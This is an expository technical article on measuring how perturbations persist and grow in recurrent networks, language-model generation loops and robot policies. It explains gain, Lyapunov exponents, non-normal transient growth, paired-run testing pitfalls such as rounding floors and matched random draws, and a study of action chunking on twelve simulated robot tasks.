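# How perturbations persist and grow in recurrent and sequential models

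## What is measured when a perturbation persists or grows

A recurrent or sequential model works in steps and carries something from each step into the next, either an internal state or its own earlier output. Examples include recurrent neural networks, state-space models, language models that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, forecasting models that start each forecast from the last one, and controllers that steer a machine and then react to the result. In these models, a small change at one step carries over into later steps. It may fade, stay roughly the same size, or grow until the run has little in common with how it would have gone without the change.

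A *perturbation* is a change to a model's state, input or output at one or more steps, compared with an otherwise identical run. It may come from hardware rounding, a noisy sensor or an attacker. The sequence of states or outputs in one run is a *trajectory*, and the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed trajectories at a given step is the *deviation*. Much of the theory is older than today's models. Ecologists and fluid dynamicists found that a system that always recovers eventually can first show a large deviation, and the same is true of learned models. A single number for "stability" can therefore mislead people deciding whether to approve a model for use.

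### One update, applied again and again

All of these models fit one equation,

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the input and F is the learned update. A plain recurrent network multiplies the state by a weight matrix, adds the weighted input and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A state-space model keeps the update linear in the state, h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t), and many recent designs compute A and B from the input. A language model computes a probability distribution from the text so far, draws a token from it and appends that token to the text. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, takes the whole context as the state of this last process. On that reading the state gains an entry at every step and never returns to an earlier value, which makes long-run notions such as "settling down" awkward to apply.

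Whether a perturbation persists or grows can depend on whether later inputs react to it. In *open loop*, both runs receive the same later inputs, regardless of the model's outputs. In *closed loop*, later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs, so a deviation can also return through the inputs. Take a one-number state h with input x and update F = 0.5h + x. In open loop, a deviation halves at every step. If the output comes back as x = 0.6h, the update becomes 1.1h and the deviation grows by 10% a step. Conversely, with F = 1.1h + x, a deviation grows in open loop but decays if a controller sets x = −0.6h. An open-loop finding of growth or decay therefore does not carry over to a closed-loop deployment. Language models are trained in open loop, on contexts from the training text, as Farid notes, but generate in closed loop, from their own samples.

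### The derivative of one step and of many

For a very small perturbation the *Jacobian* describes what one step does. This is the matrix J(t) of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and the deviation after the step is approximately J(t) times the deviation before it. Over k steps the Jacobians multiply:

deviation(t+k) ≈ J(t+k−1) ··· J(t+1) J(t) × deviation(t).

Each J(t) is evaluated at a particular point on the trajectory, so the product differs from run to run. In closed loop, where the model's output is fed back as input, the Jacobian must also include that feedback path.

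*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) uses this product to bound how strongly an earlier input can affect the current output of a sequence model. The input's influence enters the state once, passes through one Jacobian for each step in between, and leaves through the readout. If every Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by at most ρ < 1, the influence after k steps is at most a constant times ρᵏ. Training uses the transpose of the same product, as *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2022) explains, because error gradients travel backward through the Jacobians that carry perturbations forward. The conditions that let a network learn from distant inputs therefore also let perturbations persist.

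Eigenvalues and singular values both describe the size of a matrix, and using one in place of the other causes much confusion. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it keeps or reverses. Singular values measure stretching, and the largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. For a *normal* matrix, one whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so either can be used to measure stretching. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette and colleagues, 2019) explains that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues affect a signal similarly in the long run but can affect it very differently in the short run. The Schur decomposition shows why. It rewrites any matrix, in coordinates at right angles, as a diagonal part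 that holds the eigenvalues plus a triangular part through which some coordinates feed others. Only the triangular part produces temporary growth, so this growth can't be detected from the eigenvalues.

When the Jacobian changes from step to step, its eigenvalues can fail to predict whether a perturbation grows, even in the long run. Suppose the Jacobian alternates between the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both eigenvalues are zero at every step, yet some perturbations grow fourfold every two steps indefinitely.

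### Quantities and the questions behind them

| Quantity | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Deviation after k steps divided by the size of the initial perturbation | How large is the effect now? |
| Peak gain | Largest gain at any step | How far off does the run get at its worst? |
| Persistence time | Last step at which the gain is still at or above a stated fraction | From when on can one disregard the effect? |
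| Growth rate | Logarithm of the gain divided by the number of steps | How fast did the effect grow or shrink on average over these k steps? |
| Lyapunov exponent | Growth rate of an infinitesimal perturbation in the limit of infinitely many steps | Does a very small perturbation die out in the end, and at what rate? |
| Lyapunov spectrum | The exponents for all dimensions of the state, from largest to smallest | In how many directions do perturbations grow, last or vanish? |
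| Amplification envelope | Largest gain that any small perturbation can have at step k, for each k | What is the worst that a perturbation could do by then? |
| Return time | Time back to normal, in several competing versions | How long does recovery take? |

A persistence time means little unless the fraction used to define it is reported too. The word "last" matters in the definition because the gain can dip below the fraction and rise again. If a test ends while the gain is still above the fraction, it gives only a lower limit on the persistence time.

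A growth rate needs to be reported with its number of steps and the base of its logarithm. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the natural logarithm. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for physics simulations, uses base ten, so a rate of 1 means a tenfold increase per step and equals about 2.3 on the natural scale. That study also distinguishes the growth rate, which it measures over many closed-loop steps along an actual trajectory, from the largest eigenvalue of a single step at a single point.

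The Lyapunov exponent removes the dependence on both the size of the perturbation and the length of the run. A positive largest exponent means that small perturbations grow exponentially, the usual sign of chaos. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* explains that, for a model with inputs, the theory assumes the inputs come from a stationary distribution, and the exponents depend on that distribution. An exponent computed from ordinary data therefore does not bound how much a perturbation can grow under inputs chosen to destabilise the model. The full spectrum of exponents also covers the other directions. Its mean gives the rate at which a small volume of states shrinks, and exponents near zero mark directions in which a perturbation neither grows nor fades for a long time. In practice, any computed exponent is an average over finitely many steps, and the same paper used 100 steps and ten input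 sequences.

The remaining rows of the table come from ecology. *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics* (Verdy and Caswell, 2008) gives versions for discrete-time systems. Let M be the Jacobian at a stable equilibrium. The *reactivity* is the logarithm of the largest singular value of M, which measures the fastest possible growth in the first step. The amplification envelope at step k is the largest singular value of M^k, and the corresponding singular vector is the *optimal perturbation*, the one amplified most by that step. If the Jacobian varies, the product of the Jacobians replaces M^k. The optimal perturbation changes with k, so an attacker targeting step 5 would choose a different perturbation from one targeting step 50.

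The first step does not determine the rest of the envelope. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, compare continuous-time systems of two variables. Two of these systems have the same long-run decay rate and the same reactivity, about 1.05, but their envelopes differ substantially. This is a reason to report the peak gain and the step at which it occurs, as well as the model's reaction at the first step.

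Return time has at least three meanings. The *characteristic* return time is the reciprocal of the long-run decay rate, and estimates when a perturbation has fallen to 1/e (37%) of its initial size. A second version, also in Krakovská and colleagues, is the total deviation over the whole recovery divided by the initial deviation, so a large excursion counts even if it is short. *Functional diversity buffers the effects of a pulse perturbation*, a study of food webs, uses a third version, the time until the system returns to within a fixed distance of its attractor (the set of states on which it settles) and stays there.

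The threshold version resembles persistence time but uses distance to the attractor instead of distance to the unperturbed run. Suppose a model settles into a repeating cycle and a perturbation shifts it one step along that cycle. The model is back on its attractor and will stay there, but its deviation from the unperturbed run never vanishes. In a recurrent policy, whether this shift counts as recovery depends on what the agent's timing is for. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) added random vectors to the hidden state of trained maze and video-game agents, while leaving the observations unchanged, and looked for a return to a cycle. Some trajectories in the games Bossfight and Bigfish made prolonged excursions before they approached a stable regime.

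Machine learning has no agreed definition of persistence. Work on training tends to infer it from how close the largest exponent is to zero. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) defines it by where a text-generating loop ends up after an injection, and uses two competing criteria. Ecology has no single measure either, and Krakovská and colleagues catalogue 22 indicators of resilience. Two claims that a model "forgets perturbations quickly" may therefore refer to different properties.

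### A two-by-two example

These quantities can disagree even in a two-dimensional linear system. Let h(t+1) = A h(t), where A has the rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), and let the perturbation add 1 to the second coordinate at step 0. At each step, both coordinates keep 90% of their value, and the previous value of the second is also added to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so both Lyapunov exponents are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, which suggests that the perturbation decays by 10% a step.

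Repeated multiplication gives a matrix A^k with 0.9^k on the diagonal and k × 0.9^(k−1) in the upper right corner. After k steps the deviation is the vector (k × 0.9^(k−1), 0.9^k), and since the perturbation had size 1, the gain is the length of that vector:

gain(k) = 0.9^(k−1) × √(k² + 0.81).

The gain grows up to step 9 because the factor k raises it more than the power of 0.9 lowers it.

| Step k | First coordinate | Second coordinate (0.9^k) | Gain | Growth rate over k steps |
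|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.35 | +0.297 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.73 | 2.54 | +0.310 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 0.39 | 3.89 | +0.151 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 0.12 | 2.70 | +0.050 |
| 34 | 1.05 | 0.028 | 1.05 | +0.001 |
| 35 | 0.97 | 0.025 | 0.97 | −0.001 |
| 62 | 0.100 | 0.0015 | 0.100 | −0.037 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | −0.058 |

The gain peaks near 3.89 at step 9, stays above 1 until step 34 and stays above 0.1 until step 62. With 0.9^k alone, it would never exceed 1 and would stay above 0.1 only until step 21. A perturbation can therefore grow greatly for a time and have a long-lasting effect even when the exponent is negative. The characteristic return time is 9.5 steps, but the gain is still above 1/e at step 47. The deviations add up to about 102 times the initial perturbation, compared with 10 times for plain decay at the same rate.

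The sign of the growth rate in the last column depends on the length of the test. A test that stopped at step 9 would show growth of about 16% a step, while one that stopped at step 100 would show decay. Even over 1,000 steps, the rate is −0.098 and has not reached its limit. The sign is also a poor guide to whether the gain is currently rising or falling. Because the rate compares each step with the start, it is positive between steps 9 and 34 even though the gain is falling.

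The choice of perturbation matters just as much. If the same unit perturbation is added to the first coordinate instead, it shrinks by exactly 10% a step, so a test confined to that direction would agree with the decay predicted from the eigenvalue. The second coordinate is very close to the worst-case direction, for which the amplification envelope peaks at 3.91, also at step 9.

The singular values of a single step, by contrast, overestimate growth. The largest is 1.53, which over nine steps would give a gain of 46, nearly twelve times the most any perturbation reaches. The bound is valid but very loose, because a vector that A stretches the most comes out pointing in a different direction, so the next step stretches it less.

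Small changes to the numbers separate growth from persistence. With 1 in place of 0.9 on the diagonal, the exponent is zero, but the gain after k steps is √(k² + 1), which increases without limit. Kerg and colleagues prove that for larger triangular matrices whose eigenvalues all equal 1, the entries of the kth power grow at most polynomially in k, not exponentially. A single number that decays by 1% a step never grows, but it stays above a tenth of its initial size through step 229, far longer than the example with the peak. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) draws this distinction for models of brain tissue, where slow decay (from the eigenvalues) and temporary growth (from the triangular part) both enlarge the response to noise. A limit on peak gain would constrain the temporary growth but not the slow decay.

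An extreme case is a chain in which each unit multiplies its value by 1.05 and passes the result to the next. Kerg and colleagues simulate networks of this kind with 100 units. A perturbation of the first unit grows for 99 steps, to about 125 times its original size, and disappears at step 100, when it passes the end of the chain. This growth occurs even though all the eigenvalues are zero, which suggests instant forgetting.

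### Temporary growth in trained models

*Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that overall activity in a continuous-time linear recurrent network can rise before it falls if and only if the symmetric part of the connection matrix has an eigenvalue above one. The size of the rise depends on other properties of the matrix. In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that the largest singular value of the update matrix is above one, a weak requirement that trained models seem to meet easily.

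Krishna and colleagues measured how perturbations grow and shrink in Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that repeatedly apply one learned update to a Sudoku puzzle. Perturbations grew along at least one direction at every state they examined, both in a model with attention and in one without (an MLP). In the attention model, the largest one-step gain at states where the puzzle was already solved was about 27. At those same states, perturbations along the direction in which the model's state was moving usually shrank. At step 512, they shrank to between a quarter and a third of their size.

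They then followed perturbations of one ten-thousandth of the state's size along the most expanding direction. At solved states of the attention model, the typical perturbation grew about 28-fold at first, then shrank to 0.11 of its initial size by step 16. In the MLP model, it was still 1.91 times its initial size after 16 steps. Averaged over the 16 steps, the exponential growth rates are about −0.14 and +0.04 per step. The MLP model had by far the smaller one-step gain, about 6.5, so ranking the models by their largest one-step gain would give the wrong order for step 16.

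The explanation is the same as in the two-by-two example. In the attention model, the amplified perturbation comes out in a direction that barely overlaps with the direction the next step expands. The overlap is about 37 times larger in the MLP model. The evidence is limited because the perturbation runs used 12 puzzles from each group and the two values come from one trained copy of each model. The test also stopped at step 16, so the MLP model's persistence time at a fraction of 1 is known only to be at least 16 steps, and it is unclear when or whether the effect dies out.

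The same experiment shows that the gain has a ceiling. At states where the attention model was still working on the puzzle, perturbations in every tested direction, even a random one, grew to the scale of the state itself. They started at one ten-thousandth of that scale, so the gain was roughly 10,000 and could not have been much higher. Starting with a perturbation a hundred times larger would have limited the gain to about 100 and given a much lower growth rate for the same instability. The exponent avoids this problem by assuming an infinitesimal perturbation, but anyone testing with finite perturbations has to report their initial size.

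Temporary growth can also be slight and last long. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) follows an idealised stack of self-attention layers on an orbit that repeats every two layers. Each time the orbit returns to its starting point, the slowest-fading perturbation keeps 0.9987 of its size, so the orbit is stable and the exponent is about −0.0006 per layer. A suitably chosen perturbation is nevertheless 5.9% larger after the first return and decays only later. This peak is harmless. The decay rate matters more, because it corresponds to a characteristic return time of nearly 1,600 layers, more than the depth of any language model in ordinary use. Long-run stability therefore has little bearing on what happens within a real model's depth.

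### The choice of distance, and repeated perturbations

Gain depends on how one measures distance. Verdy and Caswell allow the distance to be weighted, since some components of a state may matter more than others. Suppose that in the two-by-two example an error in the first coordinate matters only a tenth as much as one in the second. In the weighted distance, the 1 in the upper right corner becomes 0.1, the largest singular value falls from 1.53 to 0.95, and every perturbation shrinks at every step. The peak disappears, and the persistence time at one tenth drops from 62 steps to 35. The system itself is unchanged, and so are its exponents, which are the same in any coordinates.

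The freedom to choose a distance is useful because a distance in which all deviations shrink (a property called contraction) can support a guarantee for every trajectory at once. But the choice can also hide growth that matters. If the first coordinate is an aircraft's altitude, giving it a weight of one tenth makes the measured deviation shrink, even though the aircraft ends up four times as far off course as the original perturbation. The distance should be based on the harm a deviation does, and chosen before computing a gain.

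Everything so far concerns a single perturbation followed by undisturbed recovery. Verdy and Caswell point out that ecosystems seldom recover this way, since the next disturbance often arrives before the response to the last one is complete. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* finds that short-term growth can predict extinction risk better than long-run stability does, particularly when disturbances are frequent. A deployed model with a noisy sensor, or with rounding errors at every step, may likewise be disturbed again before it recovers. In the two-by-two example, a unit push to the second coordinate at every step makes the deviation grow to about 100 times the size of one push, whereas in a one-dimensional system with the same exponent it would level off at 10 times.

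## Running a paired-trajectory test

The most direct way to measure a perturbation's effect is to run a model twice from the same point, once with the perturbation and once without, and record how far apart the two runs are at every step. The tester has to choose where to perturb and how strongly, which distance measure to use, how to give both runs the same random draws, and how many steps to use when fitting a growth rate. Any of these choices can change the result.

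To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, the tester repeatedly resets the deviation to a small size. *Inferring the dynamics of oscillatory systems using recurrent neural networks* (2019) gives the steps for a recurrent network: the tester lets it run until it settles, starts a second trajectory a small distance away, runs both briefly, measures the deviation, resets it to its starting size without changing its direction, and repeats. The average logarithm of the growth, per unit of time, tends towards the largest exponent. This procedure can't measure a peak gain or a persistence time, because each reset interrupts the response. To measure those, or to see what one error does in use, the tester perturbs once and lets both runs continue without resets.

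### Where to perturb, and how strongly

The test needs many starting states, drawn from the conditions in which the model will work, because growth varies from state to state. Perturbing the hidden state tests the learned update by itself, but it may create a state that no real input would produce. Perturbing the input or output simulates an error that can occur, such as a faulty sensor reading or a wrong motor command. With text, even the smallest change replaces a whole token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) therefore perturbed the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside a language model, because they could control the size of that change.

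Testing random directions is easy and estimates the typical response, but it gives little information about the worst case. Suppose a state has 1,000 dimensions, and one step amplifies a single direction 30-fold and preserves the other 999. A random perturbation has only about a thousandth of its squared length in the amplified direction, so its typical gain is about 1.4. Finding the direction with gain 30 requires derivatives or a search, so a test with random directions can't support a claim about what an attacker could do.

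A very small perturbation behaves as the Jacobian predicts and has room to grow, while a realistic one also shows effects that appear only at the size of actual errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026), a study of simulated robot arms, uses realistic perturbations, matching their size to each policy's average error in predicting actions from held-out demonstrations.

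### The precision floor and the ceiling

Because computers round numbers, a perturbation can be too small to test. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the input vectors of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The smallest perturbations were lost in rounding and left the output identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger ones changed the output, but mainly through the rounding errors they triggered. The response depended on direction as the derivatives predict only when the perturbations were larger still. In Llama with 32-bit numbers, a perturbation had to reach roughly 10⁻¹⁰ to change the final internal vector, and this threshold was about the same in directions with large and near-zero derivatives.

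The output can change like a staircase as a perturbation grows. Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step that caused it. The median ratio was exactly zero because most steps changed nothing. The means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million because a few steps caused small jumps, which became very large when divided by the tiny step size.

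Rounding error can also look like chaos. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied language models that receive a weighted average of their own predicted tokens as the next input, comparing each run with a twin that was reset to a distance of 10⁻⁶ after every step. If both runs carry rounding noise of relative size σ and the reset distance is ε, Jones estimates that the measured growth rate is the larger of the true rate and ln(√2 σ/ε). When σ and ε are both 10⁻⁶, a system with no growth would appear to have a rate of +0.35 per step. Making ε ten times smaller would raise the apparent rate to +2.65. Making it ten times larger would turn the noise term negative, so the measured rate would be the true rate of zero.

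A true exponent doesn't depend on the reset distance, so repeating the test at two or three distances can expose the artefact. Jones presents the formula as a heuristic, since rounding can also suppress separation or push a run towards a different attractor. The formula accounted for false positive exponents in early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model where one normalisation step used single precision.

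Lower numerical precision narrows the range of perturbation sizes that give a valid test. In the half-precision model that Jaca and colleagues used, the deviation between layers shrank in proportion to the perturbation until it reached a floor of about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring half-precision numbers at typical activation sizes. Their text-generation runs used perturbations of 0.00025 to 0.0005, so rounding may have contributed to the divergence they found in those runs.

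Averaging can recover a derivative that rounding obscures. Islam and colleagues added small random noise to the inputs of many forward passes and averaged the outputs. The estimated gain in one direction fell from above 900 for a single pass to about 600 for 100 passes, close to the theoretical value of 615. However, a deployed model computes each step once, so its outputs still contain the rounding effects that averaging removes.

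The deviation grows until it reaches a ceiling D, which takes about ln(D/δ)/λ steps for an initial perturbation δ and growth rate λ. With D = 1 and λ = 0.2, a perturbation of 0.0001 gives about 46 usable steps, but one of 0.1 gives only about 12. Once the deviation reaches the ceiling, its logarithm is flat, so including later steps in a fit lowers the estimated growth rate.

A flat curve can mean that the deviation has reached a ceiling or that the perturbation persists without growing. A second run with a smaller perturbation can distinguish these cases. If the deviation has reached a ceiling, both runs end at about the same deviation, so the smaller perturbation has the larger gain. If the perturbation persists without growing, the final deviation shrinks in proportion to the perturbation, and the gain is the same.

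### Choosing the distance

The distance between hidden states reveals a perturbation early, but it includes differences that may never affect the output. The distance between outputs measures the difference a user would see. A task measure, such as the position of an object that a robot is moving, best reflects the harm an error might do, but it has to be built for each task and can miss a perturbation that hasn't affected the task yet.

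The runs by Jaca and colleagues show how much this choice matters for text. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always picks the most probable token. Usually, both runs in a pair produced identical text at first, and only their hidden states differed, by an amount that sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. About a tenth of the pairs followed other patterns. In the usual pattern, a test of the output alone would show no effect until a token differed, while a short test of the hidden state might show decay.

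Jaca and colleagues found similar signs of sensitivity with several distances, including one between numerical representations of whole sentences, but growth rates measured with different distances may not be comparable. Their main measure was cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For two vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so its logarithm grows twice as fast. A rate of 0.2 in cosine distance therefore corresponds to 0.1 in Euclidean distance. They also compared sliding windows of 16 tokens, which can spread a sudden jump over up to 16 steps and make it look like gradual growth.

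### Giving both runs the same random draws

Many models draw random numbers as they run. A language model may use them to choose tokens, and a diffusion policy, which produces robot actions by gradually refining random noise, uses them to plan. Unless both runs receive the same draws, they diverge even without a perturbation. Simulation researchers call this matching of draws *common random numbers*, and *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) traces it to work in the 1950s. If the outcomes of two runs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, matching reduces the variance of their difference twentyfold, so 50 matched pairs estimate the average difference as precisely as 1,000 unmatched pairs.

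Giving both runs the same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, often doesn't keep their random draws matched. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using a simulated epidemic. Suppose one run includes a vaccine with no effect, and the program draws a random number to check whether it protected each recipient. These extra draws change which random number each later event receives, so the epidemics differ even though the vaccine does nothing. A language model can have the same problem. Jones notes that if one run ends its reasoning earlier than the other, their answers use random draws from different steps.

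Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "third token of the answer", instead of taking the next number in a sequence. An event that occurs in both runs then gets the same number whatever happened before it. Some sampling methods use a varying number of draws per event, so each draw within the event needs its own label.

Running a pair with zero perturbation checks whether the two runs are matched. If they diverge, something other than the perturbation differs between them, although agreement doesn't prove that the matching will hold once the runs take different paths. If the randomness isn't matched, the deviation is typically large from the start and hardly depends on the perturbation's size. The layout of the computation has to match as well. Jones found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit in all 448 settings tested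 when the matrix shapes stayed the same. When only the grouping of requests into batches changed, 190 of 192 chaotic loops separated by more than 1%.

Even perfectly matched draws don't produce a unique answer, because a program can use the same numbers in different ways. Physicists found this problem in the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism whose elements flip at random. Hinrichsen and Domany, in *Damage Spreading in the Ising Model*, say that damage spreads if two copies that start slightly apart move further apart under the same noise. *Stochastic dynamics of coupled systems and spreading of damage* describes two algorithms with the same probabilities for a one-dimensional Ising model. Damage never spreads with one algorithm but spreads above a certain temperature with the other.

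A token sampler has the same ambiguity. Suppose the probabilities of tokens A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in one run and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other. The sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. The runs choose different tokens 20% of the time if the segments are in the order A, B, C, but only 10% if the order is A, C, B, with the same probabilities. A closed-loop growth rate for a random model therefore depends partly on its sampler, so a test should use the sampler used in deployment and describe it.

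Matched runs show what a perturbation changes when the random draws are held fixed. To tell whether that change is large compared with the ordinary variation between runs, you also need a baseline of unperturbed runs with different draws.

### Fitting a rate and assigning a label

After the runs, the tester plots the logarithm of the deviation against the step number and fits a straight line. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) recommends fitting only the part of the curve that is nearly straight, before the deviation saturates. If no part is nearly straight, the slope isn't a useful summary. Jaca and colleagues found that straight lines generally fitted their jumps poorly, so they also reported how many tokens passed before the two texts first differed.

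The window has to be long enough to show what happens after the first response. Jones labelled loops as chaotic or periodic from 300 measured steps, then checked samples over 2,000 steps. In two sets of 96 loops labelled chaotic, 86 in one set and 92 in the other kept the label. Most of the others had behaved chaotically for a while and then settled into a cycle. In longer checks, some loops took up to 97,500 steps to settle.

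Goyal turns the fitted rates into labels with two tests. Eight perturbed runs start from each state, each run yields a slope, and λ is the mean of the slopes. The first test asks whether the effect is large enough:

|λ| ≥ ln(m)/K,

where K is the number of steps in the window and m is the smallest change of interest. With m = 2, the threshold is the rate at which a deviation would double or halve over K steps. The second test asks whether the sign is clear, and requires |λ| to be at least 2.365 times its standard error, the usual 95% criterion for eight runs. A state that passes both tests counts as unstable if λ is positive and stable if it is negative. All other states fall into a *deadband*.

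The deadband includes both states with little growth or decay and states whose runs vary too much to show either. The test should report the two groups separately, since more runs can resolve only the second. Averaging logarithms can also hide a rare large error. Suppose seven of eight runs end with half the original deviation and the eighth ends with 50 times as much. The mean logarithm corresponds to a decrease of 11%, and the state falls into the deadband, yet the average final deviation is 6.7 times the original. Where one large failure matters, the test should also report the largest gain.

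### Twelve robot tasks

Robot policies trained on human demonstrations often plan a *chunk* of several actions and carry out the whole chunk before taking a new observation. Some theoretical guarantees for this practice assume that small errors in the state of the robot and its surroundings shrink at a fixed rate while a chunk runs. Goyal tested this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting an object, hanging up a tool and turning on a tap. The tasks came from three benchmark collections, robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa.

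At each state, Goyal added random noise to the part of one action that moves the robot's hand through space. In the open-loop test, Goyal then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy replanned at every step in both the perturbed and unperturbed runs, using the same random draws. The unperturbed run also had to follow the policy, because comparing the perturbed run with the demonstrator's recorded actions would have mixed the effect of the perturbation with the difference between the policy and the demonstrator. The closed-loop test needs a trained policy, which ten of the twelve tasks had.

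The open-loop states came from demonstrations, the policies' own runs, and points where a policy had just planned a chunk. In the "lift" task, the median fitted rate over 24 steps was 0.015 per step on demonstrations and 0.019 on the policy's own runs. In the tool-hanging task, the demonstration rate was slightly higher, at 0.026 against 0.021. Errors therefore seem to carry forward in much the same way from demonstration states as from states in the policy's own runs.

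Most states fell into the deadband over 24 steps, but those with a clear label were usually unstable. Of 2,485 states in the "lift" demonstrations, 543 passed the size test, and nearly all of these passed the sign test. As a result, 21.1% of the states were labeled unstable and none stable. When Goyal fitted only the first eight steps of the same runs, 69.7% were labeled unstable.

| Demonstration states | Unstable, K = 24 | Unstable, K = 8 | Stable, K = 24 | Stable, K = 8 |
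|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 21.1% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool hanging | 31.3% | 65.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Coffee | 18.4% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Open cabinet | 3.2% | 74.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The shorter window also reverses the order of some tasks. The coffee task has far more unstable states than the cabinet task over 24 steps but far fewer over eight. But stable states are scarce at both windows. Raising m from 1.5 to 3 has a smaller effect on the "lift" result, lowering the unstable share over 24 steps from 29.8% to 15.9%. For the cabinet task, however, the share falls from 21.0% to 0.9%.

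### Why the window changes the label

Goyal attributes the difference to growth that comes early. The runs separate quickly in the first few steps and then stay roughly the same distance apart. Suppose a deviation grows steadily to 2.5 times its initial size over six steps and then stops growing. A least-squares line through the logarithms from step 0 to step K gives these results for m = 2:

| Window K | Fitted rate | Threshold ln(2)/K | Label |
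|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.087 | Unstable |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.043 | Unstable |
| 24 | 0.025 | 0.029 | Deadband |

These labels apply only if the eight runs agree closely enough to pass the sign test. The threshold falls as the window grows, but the fitted rate falls faster because more of the points lie on the flat part.

The deviation is still 2.5 times its original size at step 24, even though the test was set to detect a doubling. The logarithm of the gain divided by the number of steps is 0.038, which is above the threshold, but the least-squares slope is lower because it measures the trend across the whole window, not the change from beginning to end. With a curve of this shape, the deviation would have to grow about 2.8-fold over 24 steps to count as unstable. A deadband label therefore doesn't mean the error stayed small, so a report should give the gain at the last step as well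 as the slope.

The slope also doesn't measure how large the deviation was when growth began. Two wrong actions can produce the same growth rate even if one moves an object by a millimetre and the other by five centimetres. For a robot near a person or a fragile object, the distance is likely to matter more than the rate.

### What happens when the policy replans

In closed loop, where replanning should let a policy correct errors, Goyal found only 3 to 88 clearly stable states per task, alongside hundreds that were not clearly stable. States that were unstable in open loop almost never became stable when the policy replanned, and usually moved into the deadband or remained unstable.

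The move into the deadband is weaker evidence than it looks. Six of the ten tasks with policies used chunks of eight actions, so their open-loop rates cover eight steps while their closed-loop rates cover 24. The demonstration data show that the longer window alone can move many states out of the unstable class. The rarity of stable states is more convincing, because window length had little effect on it in the open-loop data and stable states were also rare in the RoboCasa tasks, where both tests used 24 steps.

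Goyal suggests training policies on perturbed states and the actions that recover from them, since ordinary demonstrations rarely show recovery. Earlier work on adding noise during training supports the idea, but Goyal didn't train such a policy or test whether it would produce more stable states.

The study also trained a network to predict the labels from camera images and the robot's own joint and position readings. On most open-loop data, the network distinguished unstable from stable states better than chance, but it was worse at estimating the rate itself. Closed-loop predictions were less consistent, partly because there were few stable examples. A robot might use such a predictor to decide when to replan, but the study did not test this.

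The results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who ran all the tests in simulation. Two tasks had no trained policy, so their perturbation sizes came from policies for other tasks. Each test introduced a single random error, so the results don't show how errors from successive actions accumulate or what an attacker could achieve. They also don't show that robots fail more often from states labelled unstable, or which chunk length works best.

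## Computing growth rates from a model's derivatives

The Jacobian describes the effect of every sufficiently small perturbation of a given state, whereas paired runs can easily miss the direction in which errors grow fastest. Software for training neural networks can compute the Jacobian, or its product with a chosen direction vector, to within rounding error.

### A network with one unit

A simple example is a network with one unit and no input, h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)). The tanh function is steepest at zero and flattens as its output approaches 1 or −1. The derivative of one step with respect to h(t) is 1.5 × (1 − h(t+1)²).

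A unit that starts at exactly 0 stays there. The derivative at 0 is 1.5, so a small perturbation grows by 50% a step, a rate of +0.405. The unit also has a resting point near 0.859, where the derivative is about 0.39 and a small perturbation shrinks by about 61% a step, a rate of −0.93. The weight is 1.5 in both cases, so the weight alone doesn't determine whether a perturbation grows.

A unit that starts at 0.01 passes through both regimes:

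| Step k | State | Derivative of that step | Gain | Growth rate over k steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 1.50 | 1.50 | +0.405 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 1.49 | 7.5 | +0.403 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 1.15 | 34.3 | +0.354 |
| 13 | 0.800 | 0.54 | 11.8 | +0.190 |
| 16 | 0.855 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.005 |
| 20 | 0.858 | 0.39 | 0.023 | −0.189 |
| 100 | 0.859 | 0.39 | 10⁻³⁴ | −0.782 |

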